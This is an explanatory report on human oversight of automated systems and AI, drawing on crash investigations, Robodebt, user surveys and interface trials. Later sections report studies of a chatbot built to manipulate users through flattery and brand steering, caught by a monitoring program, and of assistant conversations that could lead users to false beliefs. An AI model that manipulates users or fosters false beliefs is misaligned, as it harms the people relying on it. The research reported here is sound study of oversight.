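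The pilots in both crashes actively tried to keep control of their planes. MCAS pushed the Lion Air plane's nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew countered it every time, though only partly at the end. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the cutout switches, as the FAA had instructed after the Lion Air crash. But the plane was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. Flight data suggest that the electric trim was back on about half a minute before the crash. The crew used it twice, briefly, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

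A crew could recover from the fault. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a different crew had the same problem, used the cutout switches and landed safely. According to Indonesian investigators, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped that crew. The NTSB later objected to Ethiopia's final report, which attributed the second crash to MCAS alone. The NTSB thought the crew could have recovered the plane by following existing procedures.

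The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed, responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to show how often pilots would fail, but they are enough to cast doubt on an assumption that trained pilots will respond promptly. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training to limit the damage if pilots don't respond as expected. This advice doesn't depend entirely on hindsight, because a joint study by the FAA and the industry had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

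### One operator in a test car

Unlike the two crews, who had too much to deal with, the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had very little to do. On the evening of 18 March 2018, she had been in the driver's seat for about 19 minutes while the car drove itself around a test route, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 miles per hour, the car was then roughly 110 metres away. The software kept tracking her but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted where she was going. Fortune (2019) reported that the software changed its classification of her several times and was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians.

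By the time the software determined that a crash was imminent, the situation was beyond what Uber had designed the braking to handle. Uber had ruled out emergency braking that would only make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the operator to step in. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with these systems on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17. Uber wanted to avoid erratic braking, which can be dangerous, but turning off these safeguards meant that more depended on the operator's attention.

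The operator had to watch the road and be ready to take over. She also had to monitor diagnostic messages on a screen in the middle of the dashboard and mark events for engineers to examine later. Uber had previously put a second person in each car to help with this work, but it switched to one operator about five months before the crash. Uber could use camera footage to see whether operators were paying attention, but it rarely checked. Investigators concluded that removing the second operator had worsened the effects of this weak oversight.

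Video from the car shows the operator looking down towards her phone for long periods. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

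The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have expected it. If operators watch the road 95% of the time and a company's cars get into 40 situations where a person has to step in, on average nobody will be watching in two of them. A company that relies on every operator to be watching every time will therefore eventually have a crash, even if the operator could have prevented it.

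No one can know whether a second operator would have saved Herzberg. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that people tend to make less effort on a shared task, so two operators might both have looked away. But a second person could at least have taken over the screen, and the driver might have been less willing to look at her phone with a colleague beside her.

### A debt from an average

Pilots and test drivers have to make up for a system's limitations while operating it. Under Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, the people subject to its decisions had to make up for its limitations. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019.

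People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight because the size of each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only totals for longer periods. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how the system divided each total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. This is called income averaging. It works for someone with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs.

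A simplified example shows how averaging could produce a debt that a person did not owe. Suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, correctly reports that she has no earnings and receives the full benefit for the other half.

| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | Out of work (13 fortnights) |
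|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,600 | $0 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $600 |
| Earnings after averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit allowed on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $250 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $350 |

The system would record $800 of unreported income for each fortnight she was out of work and calculate a debt of 13 × $350 = $4,550, though she had reported all her income correctly.

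Deanna Amato's debt became a test case. The Canberra Times reported that Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, took her income for the 2012 financial year and spread it over 26 fortnights. The result didn't match what she had told the agency, so the system calculated that she owed A$2,754. Information Age reported that Centrelink sent eight letters about the debt to an address where she no longer lived. When she didn't reply, the government added a 10% penalty and took her tax refund of A$1,709.87, which was how she first learned of the debt.

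She appealed and got the money back. With help from Victoria Legal Aid, she also asked the Federal Court to decide whether the government had acted lawfully. In November 2019 the government conceded that it hadn't. The court's orders stated that the decision-maker had no evidence for the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight.

An agency that claims a debt would normally have to show that the person owes it. Robodebt's first letter instead told people to confirm or update their income by a deadline, and warned that the government would otherwise rely on the tax data. Anyone who didn't reply could end up with a debt based only on averaged income. Replying could mean finding bank statements from years earlier, or old payslips from an employer that might no longer exist. Before the scheme, Centrelink staff normally investigated a mismatch themselves and could ask the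 employer for records, so the scheme saved staff time by giving this work to recipients.

Recipients closely fit the definition of a retrofit human, because the government lacked the fortnightly figures it needed and required each recipient to supply them or accept made-up ones. People who could produce the records might get an accurate assessment. Of about 648,000 people in the later class action, roughly 202,000 had debts that were not based on averaging, which officials had largely worked out from payslips, bank statements and other information people had provided. Two people with the same work history could therefore owe different amounts if only one had kept her payslips.

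The Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have received too much in benefits, so the figures don't measure how much income averaging overstated debts or how often the system was wrong.

People could challenge their debts, and some won. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions. The government neither abandoned the method nor appealed to a court to settle whether it was legal. Review helped the people who sought it, but the scheme continued for everyone else for another two and a half years.

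### What the Royal Commission found

A royal commission, an independent public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, began investigating the Robodebt scheme in 2022. The New Daily (2023) reported that it heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, the commission identified at least three deaths by suicide that appeared to result from debt notices, and the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was confident there had been others.

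Many of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) concern design. The commission wanted Services Australia, the agency responsible for Centrelink, to design its processes mainly around the people it serves, and to allow for those who move often, have no internet access or can't easily use a computer. It also recommended testing new schemes with recipients in mind and consulting front-line staff during design. Testing with a few casual workers would probably have exposed the problem with averaging before the first letter went out.

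Evidence from the commission also changed the legal case. In 2021 Justice Murphy thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up". After the commission, the claimants returned to court with new evidence and accused the government of misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless misuse of official power. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation. He said the government had kept the scheme going despite legal advice that it couldn't lawfully use averaging to claim a debt. The settlement meant the misfeasance claim never went to trial, but the two judgments show how much an inquiry can add when it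 has the power to obtain internal records.

### Petrov's false alarm

People usually tell Stanislav Petrov's story to show what a person in the loop can do when a machine is wrong. According to VentureBeat, Petrov's job on 26 September 1983 was to pass on an alarm about five American missiles so that Soviet leaders could retaliate, but he doubted the alarm and broke protocol. VentureBeat credits him with saving the world and says he was reprimanded for it.

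Petrov gave a less straightforward account to the journalist David Hoffman, who published it in the *Washington Post* in 1999. Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. His job was to report to his superiors, and he had no power to launch missiles. When the system showed one launch and then four more, he reported a false alarm. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles.

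Petrov told Hoffman that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar showed no attack, although it could not have detected missiles until some minutes after the satellites did. He described a "funny feeling" in his gut, and in 2013 he told the BBC that he had put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. By his account, his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm. Much of the story depends on what he remembered years later.

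Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had reported an attack. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have launched nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Russia had an interest in making its system sound safe, but Petrov's report was only one step in a longer process.

His doubts were reasonable even if he felt unsure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new satellite system gives one false alarm a year and the yearly chance of a real attack is 1 in 100. An alarm is then about 100 times as likely to be false as real. If false alarms are also ten times as likely as real attacks to show only a few missiles, an alarm showing only a few is about 1,000 times as likely to be false as real. To judge an alarm this way, an officer needs to know how often the system is wrong and what a real attack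 would look like.

Petrov had some of this knowledge, which gave him an independent basis for judging the alarm, much as the call workers in Allegheny County had when a score was wrong. The case shows that a person with such knowledge can resist a frightening alarm under pressure, but not how often people do. Petrov is famous because he was right, and an officer who made the same guess during a real attack would be remembered very differently. Part of his judgment could also have been a rule, such as requiring confirmation from a second kind of sensor.

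### Who took the blame

An operator who fails to make up for a bad design may also take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can wrongly hold a human responsible for the behaviour of a system he or she had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose.

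In the early public debate after the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots took some of the blame and became a moral crumple zone, but official investigators looked well beyond them. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive said that the crews had not completely followed procedures in some cases. The NTSB aimed its recommendations at the assumptions in the design, and its chairman said that the crews had reacted differently from what Boeing and the regulator expected. In 2021 US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, and the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in a deal to avoid trial. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 after Boeing and the Justice Department reached another agreement. The only individual to stand trial was a former chief technical pilot at Boeing, whom prosecutors accused of deceiving the regulator about MCAS and a jury acquitted in 2022.

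Robodebt fits Elish's idea less well because no operator stood between the system and the people it harmed. Recipients suffered first, and many told the court they felt shame at being wrongly branded welfare cheats. Investigators later looked at the people in charge, and the royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, they were five officials and Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister and later became prime minister.

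NACC (2026) found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. In 2017, Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The report found that the other four people, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence. Some admissions to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial.

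The Tempe crash best fits the "retrofit human" problem. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the car's operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. No one at Uber faced charges for switching off the car's emergency braking or for assigning two people's work to one operator.

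But the operator had more control than Elish's definition suggests, because she could have watched the road. She bore some responsibility, but it was unfair that the people who had designed her job received so little of the blame. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, so the order in which it listed the causes had no bearing on who should face charges. It may have been easier to build a criminal case against her. A video showed where she was looking in the seconds before Herzberg died, while the company's failures were spread across many decisions by many people over months.

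## Surveys, interviews and usage records

Investigators looked closely at the Tempe operator's job only because somebody had died. To learn what such work is like on ordinary days, researchers survey and interview people who use or supervise AI, or they study records of what those people did. People can explain why they stopped checking, which a log rarely shows, but they can't report a mistake they never noticed.

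### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least weekly. Six of the seven authors worked at Microsoft, which sells such tools. Each person described up to three tasks they had done with AI, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically, how confident they were that AI could do it, and how confident they were that they could do it without AI.

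Respondents reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI for a task, on a five-point scale, went with about half the odds of reporting it. In the survey's statistical model, someone with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking would have about a 43% chance if they were one point more confident in the AI. Each extra point of confidence in oneself went with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in one's ability to evaluate the AI's output with about 36% higher odds. General trust in AI made no clear difference once the model accounted for people's confidence for the particular task.

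The survey can't show that confidence in AI stops people from thinking. An easy task may give someone good reason to trust the AI and also leave little to think about. Critical thinking could also affect confidence, because someone who checks an answer and finds a mistake will be less confident in the AI. Nobody checked whether the AI's answers were right, so people may have been right to rely on the AI in some of the 41% of examples without critical thinking.

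A "yes" to the yes-or-no question could also reflect very different amounts of thought. Before answering, participants read examples of critical thinking that included checking the tone of an email and verifying the accuracy of code. The examples helped them understand what the researchers meant, but participants could answer "yes" whether they had glanced at the tone of a message or spent an hour testing a program.

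People's explanations for not thinking critically are more informative. The most common was trust in the AI, which 83 of the 319 participants mentioned. But 44 said they lacked time, including a salesperson who risked losing the job if they missed a daily quota. Eleven said checking wasn't their responsibility, including someone who wrote marketing copy and left verification to the rest of the team. Fifty-eight said they had difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject, and 72 had trouble improving them. Some of those 72 knew that something was wrong, such as a programmer who kept asking for a different fix and kept getting the same wrong one. Warning these people that AI makes mistakes would not have helped them much.

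Participants also said that AI reduced the effort of thinking in most of the tasks they described, from 79% of tasks that involved understanding and organising ideas to 55% of those that involved evaluating work. In about 16% of the evaluation tasks, they said evaluating took more effort with AI. Lee and colleagues point out that a report of less effort is ambiguous, since a person may have done the same thinking with help, left it to the AI or done less of it. Some participants may also have meant that the task as a whole was less work.

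### Decisions people hand to a chatbot

Records of conversations don't depend on what people remember. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values or what they did next.

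A small Claude model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds of potential. In a severe case of the third kind, for example, a person handed over many decisions and actions in different parts of life. The study also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, including emotional attachment to the AI and treating it as an authority.

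Severe cases were rare. The most common was the potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate cases were more frequent, and the rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development.

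The people who came closest to being passive asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, sent the message almost unchanged and came back for the next one. They had actively sought instructions, and the researchers rarely saw them push back. In 0.018% of all conversations, the researchers found signs that someone had acted in a way that didn't fit their values, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted. This is probably an underestimate, because they could see only one conversation at a time and many people who regret a message won't return to say so.

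The study counted only cases where people handed over decisions that involve their values, so the low rates don't show that over-reliance is rare at work. A programmer who accepts code without reading it, for example, would not appear in the figures. The study could also miss someone who hands over one small decision a day in separate conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where people seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their values, probably because the signs of this often included regret. Approval therefore seems a poor guide to harm that the person hasn't noticed. However, people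 choose which conversations to rate, nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer, and some may have wanted someone else to decide.

Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, the data came from its product, and its own models rated the conversations. Outsiders can't inspect those conversations, though the researchers published their instructions to the models so that others could try the method elsewhere. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would come within one level of every human rating except "severe". The filter also removed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. Sharma and colleagues say the figures are not precise estimates.

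### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Faas and colleagues studied eight tutors on a university statistics course who, unlike Claude's users, had been assigned to supervise an AI learning assistant. Over three months, 159 students discussed exercises with the assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write comments on how the assistant should have behaved.

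The tutors worked on the loop, commenting some time after the assistant had answered, so they couldn't stop a bad answer from reaching a student. Their comments didn't automatically change the assistant either, because the lecturer first wanted to see how good they were and how they might affect its behaviour. This was a sensible precaution for the students, but it meant that the tutors saw no result from their comments for most of the term.

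One of the researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings. The team also held workshops after six and twelve weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires. They examined five characteristics of good oversight work:

- whether it is stimulating, with some variety and meaning
- whether it gives a sense of mastery, through clear goals and feedback
- whether people have autonomy in how and when they do it
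- whether it connects them with colleagues and with those affected
- whether its demands are tolerable

The tutors had few complaints about autonomy or workload, but they found the task repetitive and called it "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". They also didn't know whether their comments helped. One said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. As the term went on, they mentioned the task less and less in their weekly meetings. Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one tutor's ratings of their own mastery went up, and some tutors' ratings went down.

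In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface and, once, the assistant itself.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let them choose chats by features such as length | Valued the control and found the work less monotonous |
| Peer sharing | Let them show a chat to other tutors with a comment | Felt more of a community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave them comments on their reviews | Liked it but wanted comments more often |
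| Save for later | Let them set a chat aside | Said little about it, though one used it to discuss chats with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let them write to the student in a chat | Could act more directly, but students couldn't reply |
| Change to the assistant | Turned themes from their comments into new instructions for it | Saw that comments could matter, but wanted continuing changes |

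Ratings for mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. But at the second workshop the tutors still doubted that their comments made a difference. One asked whether anyone would value the reviews and use them to improve the AI. Improving the screen could not resolve that doubt, because the answer depended on what the lecturer did with the comments. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for a missing link between what overseers do and what happens to the system and the people it affects.

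Tutors also could not learn from the interface what counted as a good answer. One tutor noticed a problem in one chat and then the opposite problem in another. Tutors gave contradictory comments, noticed this and asked for a common standard. An interface can show people where they disagree and help them discuss it. But someone responsible for the assistant has to decide, for example, how much of a hint it should give, because otherwise the standard depends on which tutor reads the chat.

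Some possible improvements had drawbacks. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, which gave the work some meaning. But a tutor who learns statistics teaching from the assistant may become less able to judge its answers independently, like Baum and Laux's clinician who comes to share a warning system's blind spots. Tutors also wanted more contact with students, which would make it harder to keep the students' conversations private.

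The study was small and had no comparison group, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks at the end of term. Their questionnaire answers also partly contradicted what they said in the workshops, where they spoke warmly of the new sense of community. Seven of the eight rated the task the same or worse for contact with others. The researchers suggest that a little contact had made the tutors notice how much was missing.

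### When checking seems pointless

Faas and colleagues did not measure how well the tutors reviewed, so the study can't show that boredom made them miss errors. The tutors also weren't strictly passive, since they had no power to change an answer. But their complaints suggest a cause of passivity that has little to do with trusting the AI. They could see and describe its faults, but they had little reason to believe that describing them would change anything.

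The earlier model of a reviewer who checks only when it pays can include this. With the older algorithm, a check was worth 1.4 to her and took 1 unit of effort. That assumed that every error she caught would be put right. If she thinks only half of her corrections will take effect, a check is worth 0.7 and she stops, even though she trusts the algorithm no more than before. Tedium can have the same effect by increasing the effort. Once a check costs her more than 1.4, she stops even if every correction counts. (A reviewer who only has to prove that she reported an error would still have a reason to check.)

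Older research makes this plausible. Mackworth's observers watched the pointer better when he told them how well they were doing, although the tutors wanted a different kind of feedback, on the effect of their comments.

The right remedy depends on the cause. A confidence score or a warning about errors may help someone who trusts the system too much, but it offers little to someone who already distrusts it and thinks nobody reads her comments. She needs to see that a correction has changed a decision, or at least to learn why it hasn't.

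### Developers who supervise software agents

Programmers can see the effect of their corrections quickly, and they have the power to reject what an AI produces. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks with some independence. All of the developers used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

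They did much of their supervision before the agent wrote any code. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They split large tasks into small ones to make each result easier to test. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most of what they called oversight was reviewing the finished code.

Some developers reviewed the code very carefully. One said he read "every single line" when it was part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dividing attention this way is reasonable if people judge the stakes correctly.

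But careful review was hard to keep up. Developers found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and there was a lot of it. When they asked for a correction, the agent might change other parts too, so they had to review everything again. They adopted four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
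- They skimmed summaries and code for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

The first two shortcuts, relying on the plan and relying on tests, still involve judgment, because a developer who has worked through the plan and written good tests has thought hard about the result. But the agent may depart from the plan, or the tests may miss a fault. Developers knew that the second shortcut depended on good tests, and one said people must take full responsibility for the tests. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both.

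The fourth is closer to passivity, though it may not feel like it. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit", but he didn't know enough to review them effectively. Another compared two agents' answers and felt more confident if they agreed, but agreement is useful only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

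Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. During the analysis, one researcher had seen them as risky and another as a way of coping, and both can be true of the same shortcut. The interviews don't show how risky the shortcuts are because nobody counted the errors that got through. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, with experienced users who mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents that work for longer on larger tasks would leave more to review.

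Developers who worry about coding agents' mistakes don't necessarily want to supervise the agents more closely. *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, surveyed 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that get through review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. But 11 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones, and two more preferred it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened.

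### Where accounts and records disagree

The interviews give a more reassuring picture of code review than the company records that He and colleagues analysed, in which people reviewed a shrinking share of changes as AI-written code increased. The developers interviewed worked elsewhere and had volunteered to discuss oversight, so they may have been more careful. Interviews about how people review changes can also easily miss the changes that nobody reads. One developer said he sometimes reviewed an agent's code more strictly than a person's, and the records are consistent with this, showing slightly more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable human ones.

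Many job centres in Poland called the profiling system useless, yet clerks hardly ever changed a profile. A survey of attitudes alone would have suggested that clerks resisted the system.

Self-reports are also unreliable because people's confidence can be misplaced. Shaw and Nave's participants felt surer of their answers when they used a chatbot, even though it was wrong half the time. If the workers in Lee's survey were similar, some will have overestimated both the AI and their own ability to check it. Many Claude users who had apparently adopted false beliefs were also satisfied with the conversation, so asking them would probably not have revealed a problem.

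Records can also mislead because they seldom show why a person left something unchanged. A reviewer who approves something without comment may have read every line, trusted the AI, had no time, or given up commenting because nobody responded. A manager would need to ask reviewers which it was, then test some of their answers against cases with known errors.

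## Trials of interfaces meant to keep people thinking

Designers have tried to keep reviewers thinking by changing what appears on the screen and when. These changes can reduce over-reliance on an algorithm but increase under-reliance. Someone who grows more suspicious of an algorithm may catch more of its errors but also reject more of its right answers, so her final decisions may not improve. Even if they do, she may be no more skilled at the task once the algorithm is gone. Most trials have measured over-reliance, fewer have measured the quality of final decisions, and very few have tested people's skill afterwards.

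### An answer before the advice

Cognitive forcing began in medicine, where a doctor might work through a checklist or take a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They thought people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and that a forced pause might interrupt this habit.

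In their experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- The suggestion stayed hidden until the person clicked a button to see it.
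- The person answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- The person waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the simple displays and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which is best. Even with forcing, people did much worse than those who had no AI.

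| Share of people choosing the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The middle row follows from the other two, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. Correct suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. The 5-point loss could be chance, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) also describes these forcing designs as reducing reliance on correct suggestions.

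If both figures are correct, forcing people to think before every output improves decisions only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases and people behaved the same way, forcing would lead to about four more wrong answers in every 100. An office that combines forcing with an accurate algorithm could therefore reduce over-reliance but make worse decisions.

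Buçinca and colleagues found mixed evidence that people dislike the designs that help them, although their study is often cited as showing this. On average, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple displays (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust in the designs and their desire to use them were not significantly lower. The correlations show the trade-off more clearly, as people who caught more of the AI's errors tended to trust it less and to be less keen on using it. Some of this may be reasonable, since catching the AI's mistakes is a reason to trust it less.

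The researchers also tested whether forcing helps everyone equally by splitting participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among people with a high need for cognition and from 50% to 37% among the others, though the second drop could be chance. When the AI was wrong, both groups got better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the other. The benefits were unequal mainly when people also had to find the best replacement, where only the high group improved significantly.

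People with a high need for cognition also liked forcing less than the simple displays, while the other group's ratings barely changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking might therefore accept stricter forcing than the experiment used, and might gain more from it.

### When forcing didn't help

Reviewers now often have to judge a long document rather than accept or reject a single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o wrote for five tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a meeting. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans and carried it through to the draft.

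One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the AI's plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted error.

The group asked about assumptions had the lowest rate of over-reliance, but it was significantly lower only than that of the group asked the what-if question, not that of the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing over-reliance. However, the what-if group had the highest rate, so the what-if question may have distracted people. If it did, the assumptions question looks effective partly because it was compared with a question that made over-reliance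 worse.

A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, counts against the assumptions question as published. The reported odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people shown the question as for the control group. But the same analysis shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse. The analysis may have modelled the odds of inaccurate feedback by mistake, in which case its result would support the question.

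None of the questions made people significantly more likely to reject a sound draft, so there was no sign of forced under-reliance in this trial. People's ratings again did not match the results. Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

Forcing people to write a response also had no detectable added effect in a trial of warnings about manipulative chatbots. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation. Some people got a warning when the program detected manipulation, and others got a briefing beforehand. Half of the people in each set-up also had to write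 a response.

Plain warnings at the right moment reduced compliance with the chatbot's steering from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to respond in writing, compliance was 63.0%, which was not reliably different from the rate with no warning or with a plain one. Each group had only about 30 people, so the trial can't show that requiring a written response did harm. But it also provides no evidence that the extra step is worthwhile, which designers should have before adding it.

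The plain warnings also worked without making people better at pointing out manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the warnings made no clear difference to this. So a person's behaviour may improve even if she can't say what was wrong with the advice. (The reverse can happen too, as in experiments where people recognised that a chatbot was steering them and still chose what it promoted.)

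Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 373 people made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

Forcing may have failed there because of the kind of question people had to answer. Someone who looks again at a photograph of a meal may notice rice that the AI missed, but another 30 seconds spent considering whether a patient will become violent may not bring anything new to mind. Forcing gives people time to use what they know, so it should help most when they know something the algorithm doesn't, as the call workers in Allegheny County did.

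### Explanations that are easier to check than the task

In most experiments, explanations have not reduced over-reliance on AI, and in some they have made people accept more of its outputs, right and wrong alike. Many designers have hoped that people who could see the reasons for an AI's output would notice when those reasons were bad. Buçinca and colleagues think that people often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine what it says.

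Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest instead that people roughly weigh whether checking an AI is worth the effort. When an AI explains its answer to a question about a text, a person usually has to read the text to check the explanation, which is most of the work of answering the question herself. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, an explanation gives her little reason to check. This account resembles the earlier model of a reviewer who checks only when it is worthwhile, and a good explanation would be one way to make checking easy enough.

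The researchers tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four possible exits from a maze was the true one. The AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people found it on their own. Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

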